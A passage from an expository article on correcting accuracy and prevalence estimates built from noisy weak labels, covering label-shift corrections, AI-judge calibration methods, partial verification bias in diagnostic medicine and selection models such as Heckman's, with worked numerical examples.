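with n pool cases, m₀ trusted negatives and m₁ trusted positives. With 400 positives and 100 negatives, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points. With 250 of each, it falls to 2.4.

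Once the hospital knows the mix, it can also correct the probabilities for individual cases. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the rule, which is to multiply each label's probability by its share of the new data divided by its share of the old, then rescale so the probabilities add up to 1. Here the factors are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for positives and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for negatives. In the trusted set, a case with a positive weak label had a 94.7% chance of being truly positive. Multiplying 0.947 by 0.625 and 0.053 by 2.5, then rescaling, gives the 82% in the table. The hospital can also use these factors as importance weights when training a model on the trusted cases.

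All this depends on the error rates staying the same. A fixed program's error rates will stay the same under label shift, but people's may not. Lipton and colleagues cite cognitive science research showing that people classify an item differently depending on the other items they see with it. A radiologist who has just seen many pneumonia cases in a row may read the next image differently.

### More than two labels

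With more than two labels, the same reasoning gives one equation for each weak label. The share of the pool with weak label i is

P(ỹ = i) = Σⱼ P(ỹ = i | y = j) · P(y = j)

The probabilities P(ỹ = i | y = j) form a table C, the transition matrix, which classification researchers usually call a *confusion matrix*. In matrix form, the equations are (weak label shares) = C × (true label shares), so

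true label shares = C⁻¹ × (weak label shares)

For the X-rays, the columns of C are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). Multiplying the inverse of C by (0.55, 0.45) gives (0.5, 0.5), as before. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues already described this as the standard procedure. Lipton and colleagues call it *black-box shift estimation*, because the user needs only the weak labeler's outputs. They proved that the estimate converges to the true mix, even if the weak labeler is biased or inaccurate, as long as label shift holds, every label in the pool also occurs in the trusted set, and C has an inverse. The method estimated the shift accurately in their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, but they created the shift by resampling the classes, which guaranteed that label shift held.

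Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method for classifiers that output probabilities. It starts from the trusted set's mix, adjusts every case's probabilities to that mix, averages them to get a new mix, and repeats until the mix stops changing. With the X-ray figures, the estimated share of positives falls from 80% to 67%, then 59%, then 54%, and settles at 50%. In tests on artificial data, they trained a network on equal numbers of two classes and applied it to data in which one class made up 10%. The repeated adjustment gave an estimate of 14.7% for that class, and the matrix method gave 18.1%.

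Part of the matrix method's error may arise because the matrix was calculated on the classifier's own training data, where a classifier usually looks more accurate than it is. If the estimated sensitivity and specificity are too high, the correction is too small. Lipton and colleagues use held-out data instead. The repeated adjustment requires reasonably accurate probabilities. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) notes earlier work in which this kind of maximum-likelihood method did worse than the matrix method when researchers applied it naively.

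### When the matrix is too close to singular

A matrix without an inverse is *singular*. With two labels, the matrix is singular when q₁ + q₀ = 1. The weak labeler is then equally likely to mark an item positive whether its true answer is positive or negative, so its labels carry no information about the mix. The quantity q₁ + q₀ − 1 is *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect labeler and 0 in this case.

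A matrix estimated from data is rarely exactly singular, but J can easily be small, and the formula divides by it. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, J is 0.2, and even with 250 trusted cases of each kind, the 95% interval for a pool that is half positive would run from about 28% to 72%. The estimate can also fall below 0% or above 100%.

In a real example from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the language model Mistral Large judged a smaller model's answers to law questions. The smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, was right 33% of the time, but the judge marked 72% of its answers correct. The judge's J on these answers was only about 0.14, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate was 2%, with an interval from 0% to 38%. Fiedler also cites a 2003 analysis showing that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one.

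With several labels, a matrix can be nearly singular even if the weak labeler handles most of them well. Suppose the labels are "correct", "minor error" and "major error", and the labeler struggles to tell the two kinds of error apart:

| Weak label | True "correct" | True "minor error" | True "major error" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "Minor error" | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
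| "Major error" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If the true shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, the weak label shares will be 50%, 25.5% and 24.5%. If sampling noise shifts one percentage point from "major" to "minor", the weak label shares become 50%, 26.5% and 23.5%, and the corrected shares jump to 50%, 40% and 10%. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) similarly warns that inverting the matrix might amplify slight errors in it.

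The matrix's *smallest singular value*, σ_min, measures this sensitivity. It is small when two very different true mixes produce nearly the same weak labels. Lipton and colleagues proved a bound on the squared error of the estimated label weights that grows in proportion to 1/σ_min². They define σ_min on the table of joint probabilities P(ỹ, y), so a label that is rare in the trusted set also makes σ_min small. For a perfect labeler, σ_min equals the share of the rarest label. The bound also grows with the size of the true weights, which are large for labels that are much more common in the pool than in the trusted set. They therefore advise a user who can choose the trusted cases, but doesn't know the pool's mix, to give every label an equal share.

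There is no universal cutoff for when a matrix is too close to singular, so Lipton and colleagues let the user set one in advance. If σ_min falls below it, their algorithm gives every case a weight of 1. Other methods add a penalty that pulls the weights towards 1. Both reduce noise by moving the weighted mix back towards the trusted set's own mix, which is a poor default for a user who knows that mix is wrong.

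Merging labels is often better. In the example, the user can combine the two kinds of error and still learn that 50% of the pool is correct. The result is exact because the labeler marks both kinds "correct" 10% of the time. If those rates differed, the combined rate would depend on the mix of minor and major errors, which the user doesn't know. Lipton and colleagues also suggest using the labeler's probabilities instead of its final labels, since a label that the labeler never picks may still get a higher probability when it is true.

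A scale with more possible labels also requires more trusted cases. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that scored 1,000 papers on a six-point scale and avoided the extremes. With 200 calibration cases, the correction moved the average estimated number of "weak accept" papers from 312 to 265, much closer to the true 250, but made the standard error about five times as large.

### Corrections for AI judges

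Companies and researchers now often use a language model as a judge, to mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect. People then label a small *calibration set*, which serves as the trusted set. Lee and colleagues compared five ways to estimate the true share of correct answers when the calibration and test sets have different mixes. The X-ray example, where the truth is 50%, gives these results:

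| Estimator | Result | What must be equal in both sets |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weak labels | 55% | Nothing, but missed positives and false alarms must cancel out |
| Gold labels alone | 80% | The share of true positives |
| Prediction-powered inference | 59% | The average difference between true and weak labels |
| Trusted set's chance of "yes" for each weak label | 67% | The chance that a given weak label is right |
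| Rogan-Gladen | 50% | Sensitivity and specificity |

In their simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the test accuracy at 50% and varied the calibration accuracy from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. But they gave the judge the same error rates in both sets, so the result confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real judges' error rates stay the same. They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. It removed most of the bias for all six models, but they split the votes into calibration and test sets at random, so this didn't test mismatched sets.

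Protection against a different mix makes estimates less precise. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, January 2026), the calibration set is a random sample of the data. The paper proves that, under this condition, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. A tuned version, PPI++, does better still. The paper also estimates how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, using about 40 to 50 human labels for each pair. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is too wide to be useful.

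For two labels, one formula covers most of these methods:

estimate = (trusted share of positives) + λ × (pool share of positive weak labels − trusted share of positive weak labels)

In the X-ray example, the estimate is 80% + λ × (55% − 76%). Ordinary prediction-powered inference sets λ = 1 and gives 59%. PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the variance, here about 0.6, and gives roughly 67%. Fiedler proved that the only unbiased choice for a trusted set with a different mix is λ = 1/J, which turns the formula into Rogan-Gladen. With J = 0.7, λ is 1.43 and the estimate is 50%. PPI++ is therefore the most precise method but has a larger bias in this example than the ordinary version, because it relies more on the trusted set's mix. Chen, Lu and colleagues leave label shift to future work.

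If people can label a random sample of the test data, they may not need the judge. Lee and colleagues derived a condition that a judge must meet before the Rogan-Gladen estimate can be more precise than the same number of human labels on test cases, even with unlimited judge labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

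### Reusing one calibration set

If a judge's error rates are fixed, a company can measure them once and reuse them for every new model it evaluates. Fiedler tested this in May 2026 with questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two judges read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models.

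On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw labels put Gemma 13 points behind, and the shared correction made the error worse, putting it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much poorer at recognizing Gemma's correct reasoning, with a sensitivity of 0.75 compared with 0.99 for Qwen. On mathematics, the models were almost tied, but the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's J did not differ clearly between the two models on mathematics, so a company that checked only for a clear difference in J would have missed the problem.

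Fiedler derived the bias in large samples. If q₁ and q₀ are the true rates on the new data and q₁′ and q₀′ are the reused ones, then

bias = [θ(q₁ − q₁′) − (1 − θ)(q₀ − q₀′)] / (q₁′ + q₀′ − 1)

Dividing by J enlarges any mismatch in the error rates. On biology, separate calibration with PPI++ got the sign right, but it put Gemma 15 points ahead when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value. The comparison favored PPI++ because Fiedler drew the calibration questions at random from the same benchmark. A company whose experts could check only the easier questions wouldn't have that advantage.

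### Selection on difficulty

As Saerens and colleagues state, all these label-shift corrections require labeled examples to be selected only by their true labels, not by their inputs. Trusted sets made up of easy cases usually violate this condition. In the hospital's archive, the confirmed pneumonia cases have to look like pneumonia cases in general. If the archive contains only clear-cut images, the estimates of sensitivity and specificity will be too high.

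Suppose half of a pool is easy and half is hard, and the trusted set contains only easy cases:

| | True positives | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 70% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Hard half | 30% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 56% |
| Whole pool | 50% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 62.5% |

The correction fitted to easy cases gives (0.625 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 ≈ 61%, but the true figure is 50%. It removes less than 2 of the 12.5 points of bias in the raw weak labels. Fiedler's formula gives the same error: [0.5 × (0.84 − 0.9) − 0.5 × (0.59 − 0.8)] / 0.7 ≈ 0.107, or about 11 points too high. The whole-pool rates would give the right answer, but the user can't measure them on easy cases.

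Lee and colleagues acknowledge that features such as an answer's length or style may change a judge's error rates. They suggest estimating the rates and correcting within each group, then combining the results. In this example, that gives 70% for the easy half and (0.56 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.2 = 30% for the hard half, which average to the correct 50%. But the method requires trusted hard cases, where J is only 0.2. With 450 easy and 50 hard trusted cases, the standard error of the combined estimate would be about 17 percentage points.

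If difficulty is recorded and is the only thing that affected selection, the user can ignore the weak labels and reweight the gold labels by difficulty instead. The same 500 cases then give an estimate of 50% with a standard error of about 3.4 points. This method again assumes covariate shift, so it fails if the trusted set also has a different share of positives within each difficulty level. The grouped Rogan-Gladen correction allows for that difference, as long as the error rates within each level stay the same.

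If difficulty isn't recorded, the user sees only that the weak labels have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 on the easy trusted set, and that 62.5% of the pool's weak labels are positive. A pool with no hard cases, in which about 61% of the true answers are positive, would produce the same numbers.

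## What has medicine learned from verifying only some patients?

Doctors have a similar problem with trusted labels. The most reliable test for a disease, the *reference test*, is often expensive, painful or risky, so doctors give it mostly to patients who tested positive on a cheaper test. Men with high levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in their blood often have a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue to look for cancer, but men with low levels usually don't. Cardiologists also tend to reserve angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, for patients with an abnormal stress test.

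Suppose researchers then measure the cheap test's accuracy using only the patients who had both tests. Most of the sick people whom the cheap test missed never had the reference test, so the researchers leave them out and overestimate sensitivity. They also leave out most of the healthy people with negative results, so they underestimate specificity. These errors are called *partial verification bias*. The cheap test corresponds to the weak labeler, and the reference test supplies the trusted labels. Cases enter the trusted set here according to their weak labels, whereas in the earlier hospital archive example they entered according to their true labels.

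The mistake is common. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, cites a review that found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of 145 studies. Other reviews cited there found the bias in at least a third of 54 pediatric studies, in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary disease, and in 54% of 112 studies of various tests. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, report that the share of studies correcting for the bias rose from 29% in 1978–1981 to 62% in 1990–1993. Doctors still check patients selectively. In *Diagnostic Indications and Endoscopic Correlates of Fecal Occult Blood Testing* (2026), 71% of hospital patients with a positive stool test for hidden blood had an endoscopy, compared with 29% of those with a negative one.

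### The Begg-Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It relies on the share of sick people among patients with the same test result, which selective checking can leave unchanged. Suppose 1,000 patients take a cheap test:

| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 200 | 800 |
| Verified by the reference test | 180 | 80 |
| Verified and diseased | 120 | 8 |
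| Verified and healthy | 60 | 72 |
| Estimated diseased among all patients | 133.3 | 80 |
| Estimated healthy among all patients | 66.7 | 720 |

Among the verified patients, the test was positive for 120 of 128 diseased people and negative for 72 of 132 healthy ones. That gives a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 55%. The correction takes three steps:

1. Find the share of diseased patients among verified positives (120/180 = 66.7%) and among verified negatives (8/80 = 10%).
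2. Apply each share to everyone with that test result. This gives the last two rows of the table.
3. Recalculate both rates. Sensitivity is 133.3 / (133.3 + 80) = 62.5%, and specificity is 720 / (720 + 66.7) = 92%.

The test misses more than a third of disease cases and raises few false alarms, but the uncorrected figures make it look like a test that rarely misses disease and raises many false alarms.

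The second step requires the reference results to be missing at random (MAR) given the test result: P(S=1 | ỹ, y) = P(S=1 | ỹ). Among patients with the same test result, doctors must be equally likely to verify the sick and the healthy, and they must verify at least some negatives. If doctors also used other recorded information, such as age or a scan, to decide whom to verify, the analyst can follow the same steps within each group of patients who share that information. The correction gives the same answer as inverse-probability weights, which here count each verified positive 1.11 times and each verified negative 10 times.

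The Rogan-Gladen correction fails here because selective checking has distorted both error rates in the trusted set. With the uncorrected sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 55%, it gives a disease prevalence of −53%, while the Begg-Greenes estimate is 21%. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the trusted cases were selected by their weak labels or by their true ones.

### Corrections in real studies

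El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022), in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, studied a test in which doctors draw cells from a breast tumor through a thin needle. The reference test was histology, the examination of a tissue sample. Without correction, the needle test had a sensitivity of 97%. The Begg-Greenes correction lowered this to 86%, while specificity stayed above 99%. *Multiple imputation*, which fills in the missing diagnoses many times from a statistical model and averages the results, gave a sensitivity of 87%.

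The correction may overestimate how many cancers the needle test missed. Of the 771 tumors with a negative needle test, 139 had histology, and 24 of those (17%) were cancers. Applying that rate to the other 632 tumors adds 109 missed cancers. But doctors followed 472 of those 632 with scans for 18 months and found only one cancer, whereas a rate of 17% implies about 82. Even a follow-up that missed half of all cancers should have found about 40. One possible reason is that doctors ordered histology partly because of clinical examinations. El Chamieh and colleagues didn't have those records, so even the imputation model, which allowed for age, tumor size and scan results, couldn't allow for the examinations.

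Sometimes the correction changes specificity but barely changes sensitivity. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, applied it to a prostate screening study that used MRI, ultrasound and PSA tests. Doctors advised a biopsy for any man with at least one positive result, so the correction used a separate disease rate for each of the eight combinations of results. Of 403 men, 166 had a biopsy, which found significant cancer in 16. After correction, specificity rose from 51% to 79% for MRI, from 49% to 78% for ultrasound and from 81% to 92% for PSA. The sensitivity of MRI rose only from 87.5% to 87.9%.

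This apparent stability depends on one man's biopsy. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only he had a biopsy, and it found no significant cancer, so the correction treats the other 220 as having none. If it had found significant cancer, the correction would have counted all 221 as missed cancers, and the estimated sensitivity of MRI would have been about 7%. He had the biopsy because a computer system that reads scans had identified a lesion, so he wasn't a random choice from the group.

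Correcting for partial verification can change estimates of a test's accuracy much more when doctors verify few patients. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, reanalyzed a study of diaphanography, an examination that shines light through the breast to detect cancer. Only 88 of the 900 patients had a biopsy. The correction lowered estimated sensitivity from 79% to 29% and raised estimated specificity from 80% to 97%. In a study of liver scans, where 344 of 650 patients had the reference test, estimated sensitivity fell only from 89.5% to 83.6%.

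### When the checks find few missed cases

In the worked example, the corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the 8 diseased patients among the verified negatives, because each represents ten people. With 7 such patients, sensitivity would be 65.6%, and with 9 it would be 59.7%. One patient out of 1,000 therefore moves the result by about three percentage points, and chance could easily change the count by more than one. A 95% interval for the 10% disease rate among the verified negatives runs from about 5% to 19%, which corresponds to a sensitivity from about 77% down to 47%.

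The estimate is even less stable with fewer verified negatives. If doctors had verified only 10 negatives and found one diseased patient, the correction would still give 62.5%, but finding none would give 100% and finding two would give 45%.

Cronin and Vickers studied this problem with a simulated screening program of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen sick person has a higher test result than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They set the true AUC to 0.75 and verified about 10% of people, selecting those with higher results more often. Verification depended only on the test result, so MAR held exactly.

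The correction was right on average, but individual results varied widely. In five runs on the same simulated people, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. Over 2,000 runs, the middle 95% of estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study that verified everyone would have needed only about 100 people for similar precision. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 77% of runs. Cronin and Vickers calculated these intervals by *bootstrapping*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data, so if the data contain no missed cases, the new samples won't contain any either.

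They then kept the share of people verified at 10% but spread the checks much more evenly, from 6% of those with the lowest results to 14% of those with the highest. The middle 95% of estimates narrowed to 0.68–0.82, and the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. When they instead verified 60% of people but almost nobody with a low result, the estimates ranged from 0.55 to 0.82, and the intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. About 500 well-spread checks were therefore more useful than 3,000 concentrated on people with high results.

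Published studies have the same weakness. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a test for human papillomavirus, a cause of cervical cancer, that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The researchers had found no missed cases, and a single one would have reduced the sensitivity to 70%. But a study of heart scans with 14,273 patients included 32 missed cases and reported a sensitivity of 65%. If there had been 25 or 40 missed cases instead, the sensitivity would have changed only to 68% or 62%.

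*An effective screening tool for uncovering degenerative cervical myelopathy* (Nouri, Bouhalassa and colleagues, 2026) tests a checklist for a disease that compresses the spinal cord in the neck. Of 69 patients with a positive score, 57 had an MRI scan, and 29 of those had the disease. Of 131 patients with a negative score, only 26 had a scan, and one had the disease. Correcting for the unscanned patients lowered sensitivity from 96.7% to 87.4%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 100%. A second diseased patient among those 26 would have lowered it to about 78%. The abstract gives only the uncorrected 96.7%. The 26 were also scanned for other medical reasons, so they may not represent the unscanned patients with negative scores.

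### Correcting the dataset by resampling

The Begg-Greenes method corrects sensitivity and specificity, but researchers may want a corrected dataset for other analyses. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, adapted a method from ecology to produce one. They estimate each patient's chance of verification from the test result, then draw new samples from the verified patients, with each patient's chance of selection inversely proportional to that estimate. In the worked example, each draw is nine times as likely to pick a given verified negative as a given verified positive. A new sample of 260 patients would contain about 52 positives and 208 negatives, the same proportions as in the full group. Arifin and Yusof calculate sensitivity and specificity in each new sample and average the results.

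This method had little bias in simulations, but its standard errors were larger than those of older methods. The 2025 version draws samples as large as the full group, so each has 1,000 patients in the example instead of 260. A second variant also makes diseased patients half of each sample, which gives a more precise estimate of sensitivity when the disease is rare. Because this changes the disease rate, researchers can't estimate the chance that a positive result is correct directly from the variant's samples.

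In one test with 200 patients, 40% of them diseased, and a true sensitivity and specificity of 60%, the 2022 method estimated sensitivity with a standard error of 10.5 percentage points. The new versions reduced the error to 9.0 and 8.4, but the Begg-Greenes method's was lower, at 7.2. Resampling is therefore more useful for producing a corrected dataset than for making estimates more precise, since a larger sample still contains copies of the same 8 missed cases.

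Small studies of rare diseases remained difficult for every method. With 200 patients, 10% of them diseased, and a true sensitivity of 90%, the corrected estimates averaged between about 78% and 84%. Part of this error came from the simulation itself, because Arifin and Yusof discarded every dataset in which any combination of test result and disease status was empty. This removed the datasets with no missed cases, which produce sensitivity estimates of 100%.

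### When the other patients get a weaker reference test

Researchers often have some information about patients who didn't get the best reference test. For example, they may follow these patients and count those who stay well as healthy. Using different reference tests for different patients causes *differential verification bias*. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021), if positives get a better reference test than negatives, both sensitivity and specificity will look too high. In one study it cites, of lung scans for blood clots, 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had angiography and the other 74 had only follow-up.

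In the worked example, the estimated disease rate implies 72 diseased people among the 720 unverified negatives. Suppose follow-up detects only 18 of them and produces no false positives. If researchers combine these results with those of the verified patients, sensitivity is 120 / (120 + 8 + 18) = 82% and specificity is 93%, compared with Begg-Greenes estimates of 62.5% and 92%. The data look almost complete because every patient with a negative test now has a diagnosis, but most of the diseased patients the test missed are labeled "healthy".

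Giving everyone the same weak reference test can have the opposite effect. Broemeling describes a new test with a true specificity of 70%. Only 74 (62%) of the 120 people whom a weaker reference test classifies as healthy test negative on the new test, so the new test looks less specific than it is.

El Chamieh and colleagues handled differential verification with a Bayesian model that treats histology as perfect and follow-up as about 85% accurate. They assumed the 85% figure before the analysis, and the results depend partly on it. They also point out that a cancer found 18 months later may not have been there at the time of the needle test.

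### From patients to AI outputs

Suppose an AI judge reviews 1,000 programs and marks 200 as faulty. Engineers check 180 of those and 80 of the other 800, with the same results as in the patient table. The judge's weak label corresponds to the cheap test, and the engineers' check to the biopsy. On the checked programs, the judge appears to catch 94% of the faulty ones, but the figure falls to 62.5% after correcting for the unequal rates of checking. A company that checked only the marked programs would learn nothing about the faults the judge misses.

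Researchers have encountered the same bias with software labels. Some programs search health records for patients with a particular disease. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (2024) warns that validating such a program on a sample with extra positives gives wrong accuracy figures unless researchers account for how they drew the sample. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI systems that assess thyroid lumps. The lumps that surgeons remove are mostly suspicious ones, so a system trained and tested only on removed lumps will probably perform better in testing than among ordinary patients.

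For outputs that people can check, such as programs, companies have some advantages over hospitals. Cronin and Vickers suggest giving the reference test to a random sample of negatives, but they note that this exposes people with no sign of disease to unnecessary procedures. Researchers can still do it when the test is safe. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (2026), all children with a positive heart screening and a random sample of those with a negative one had a full ultrasound scan. Checking a random program takes an engineer's time but doesn't risk a patient's health. The company can also record exactly how it chose each program, whereas doctors may act on impressions they don't record.

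The checks still need to be independent of the judge. In the heart study, experts assessed the full scans blind. An engineer who sees that the judge has approved a program may look less carefully, and the trusted labels would then repeat some of the judge's mistakes. A company that runs a few automated tests on unmarked programs, or waits for users to complain, creates differential verification bias, because faulty programs will count as correct if neither the tests nor the users reveal the faults.

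The comparison with medicine fails for outputs that nobody can check. A doctor can usually perform a biopsy on a patient with a negative test, even if there is normally no reason to. In the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, men had biopsies regardless of their PSA level. Cronin and Vickers used the trial's data to estimate that an earlier study may have missed well over 100 cancers in a low-PSA group where it appeared to have found none. An equivalent trial for very complicated programs would require engineers who could recognize the faults, and choosing the programs at random doesn't help if they can't.

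Suppose half of the 800 unmarked programs are too complicated to check, and all 80 checked ones are simple. The Begg-Greenes correction would apply the simple programs' 10% fault rate to the complicated ones. If 30% of the complicated ones were actually faulty, the judge would have missed 40 + 120 = 160 faulty programs, not the 80 the correction would estimate, and its sensitivity would be 45%, not 62.5%. The engineers would find 8 faulty programs among the 80 they checked whether the fault rate of the complicated ones was 10% or 30%.

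## What if cases were checked for reasons nobody recorded?

The corrections for patients and programs need a file that shows why reviewers checked some cases and not others, but often the file doesn't show this. An engineer may skip a program because checking it would take all afternoon, and never record the reason. After a cardiac arrest, doctors who expect no recovery may withdraw life support, so nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) notes that such decisions may depend on bedside factors that nobody measured, which makes it hard to justify the assumptions needed to recover the missing outcomes. These labels are missing not at random (MNAR).

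Suppose 1,000 cases look alike in every recorded feature, including their weak label. Reviewers can check 500 of them, and the weak labeler is wrong on 10% of those. They can't check the other 500, where it is wrong on 50%. The true error rate is (50 + 250)/1,000 = 30%. The reviewers verify 200 of the cases they can check, find 20 errors, and don't record why they skipped the other 800.

Every correction described so far puts the error rate at 10%. The importance weights all equal 1, because the trusted cases and the pool have the same recorded features. The Begg-Greenes method applies the 10% rate to every case with the same weak label, and prediction-powered inference relies on the same 200 comparisons. Double robustness doesn't help either, because the user gets both the chance of checking and the error rate wrong. The user assumes that reviewers had a 20% chance of checking any case,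 but the chance was 40% for one half and zero for the other. The user also predicts a 10% error rate for the unchecked half, where the actual rate is 50%.

The missing piece is r, the error rate among the 800 unchecked cases:

true error rate = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × r

The corrections give r as 10%. The true value is 280/800 = 35%, but it can't be determined from the 1,000 records. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out that hidden labels can make it look as if the relation between inputs and truth has changed. A user who mistook this for concept shift might order new gold labels under better guidelines, but those labels would come from the same checkable half.

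### A test on housing data

In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested how MNAR selection affects these methods, using data in which they knew every true value. The dataset has 46,418 observations of housing price, income, nighttime light and road length, with predictions of all four from satellite images. They hid most of the prices, but an observation priced above the 60th or 80th percentile, depending on the test, was 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have its price left in. With the 60th-percentile cutoff and a factor of 5, the most expensive 40% of observations would make up about 77% of a small labeled sample.

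Song and colleagues then estimated how price depends on the other three variables, using five prediction-powered methods and an ordinary regression on the labeled cases alone. All six gave biased results. The bias generally grew with the factor and varied between coefficients. Some estimates were close to the true values, but they regard those as accidents. Because the ordinary regression was also biased, ignoring the weak labels would not have avoided the problem.

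The housing test is a mild case of MNAR. Selection depended only on price, so this was a form of label shift. An analyst who knew the selection factor was 5 could have removed most of the bias by giving each expensive observation a weight of 1/5. The six methods failed because none used the selection rule. For the 1,000 look-alike cases, even knowing the rule wouldn't be enough, because half of them had no chance of being checked.

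### Modeling the reviewers' choices

Economists have the same problem with wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. In the 1970s James Heckman proposed modeling the selection and the outcome together:

a case gets checked if a(z) + v > 0
outcome = b(x) + e

Here z stands for the recorded features that affect whether a case is checked, and x for those that affect the outcome. The unrecorded part of the decision to check is v, and the unrecorded part of the outcome is e. Heckman assumed that v and e follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) treats a nonzero ρ as a sign that the data are missing not at random (MNAR).

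Under this model, the average outcome among checked cases is b(x) + ρσλ, where σ is the standard deviation of e. The term λ, the *inverse Mills ratio*, is the average of v among checked cases and depends only on the share that reviewers check. *Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization* (2022) describes Heckman's two steps. The analyst first fits a model of which cases reviewers checked and uses it to calculate λ for each case, then regresses the outcome on x and λ using only the checked cases.

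Suppose an AI judge scores essays out of 100, and the outcome is how many points its score differs from an expert's. Reviewers check 20% of essays on busy days and 60% on quiet days, always preferring easy ones. Among the checked essays, the judge's average error is 5 points on busy days and 8.8 points on quiet days. λ is 1.40 on busy days and 0.64 on quiet days, so each unit of λ lowers the average error by (8.8 − 5)/(1.40 − 0.64) = 5 points. If reviewers checked every essay, λ would be 0 and the average error would be 5 + 1.40 × 5 = 12 points, which is higher than the average among checked essays on either kind of day.

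This answer assumes that busy days change the share of essays reviewers check but not the essays themselves. If students hand in sloppier work in busy weeks, it is wrong. It also assumes that v follows a normal distribution. If v were spread evenly over a range instead, the same two averages would imply 12.6 points. The difference is small here because reviewers checked as many as 60% of the essays on quiet days, leaving less to extrapolate. *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (2014) replaces the normal distribution with one in which extreme values are more common, but the user still has to choose a shape.

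Economists call the requirement for a variable like busyness an *exclusion restriction*. Without such a variable, the correction depends entirely on the assumed shapes of the equations and the distribution. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that Heckman's model can still give an answer, but that its estimates can be poor. That paper and *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) replace the assumption of a normal distribution with conditions on the selection equation, which are also assumptions about an unseen process.

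Credible excluded variables are hard to find, according to *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024). But researchers can sometimes create one. The paper cites a study of Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment, in which researchers randomly varied how hard they tried to follow up with each participant. A company could similarly give reviewers extra time on randomly chosen batches.

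Heckman's approach can't help with the 1,000 look-alike cases. A version for right-or-wrong outcomes would have three unknowns: the reviewers' tendency to check, the weak labeler's tendency to err, and ρ. The data provide only two numbers, the share of cases checked (20%) and the share of checked cases that the weak labeler got wrong (10%).

### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

When a judge refuses bail, nobody can see whether the defendant would have committed another crime if released. Machine learning researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which a past decision determines whether the outcome becomes known. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the problem's formal statement to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues and links it to verification bias in medicine.

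Different judges may decide the same case differently. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this in a method called *contraction*. They started with the defendants released by lenient judges, whose outcomes they knew, and used an algorithm to pick the riskiest for detention until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. They could then compare the crime rate among the defendants still released with the rate among those the stricter judge released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) calls the method heuristic and restates the idea in terms of instrumental variables, the economists' name for variables like busyness. The instrument here is the reviewer assigned to the case.

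Suppose a manager assigns cases to four reviewers at random, so that each receives the same mix of easy cases (10% wrong weak labels) and hard ones (50% wrong). They differ in how much they are willing to check:

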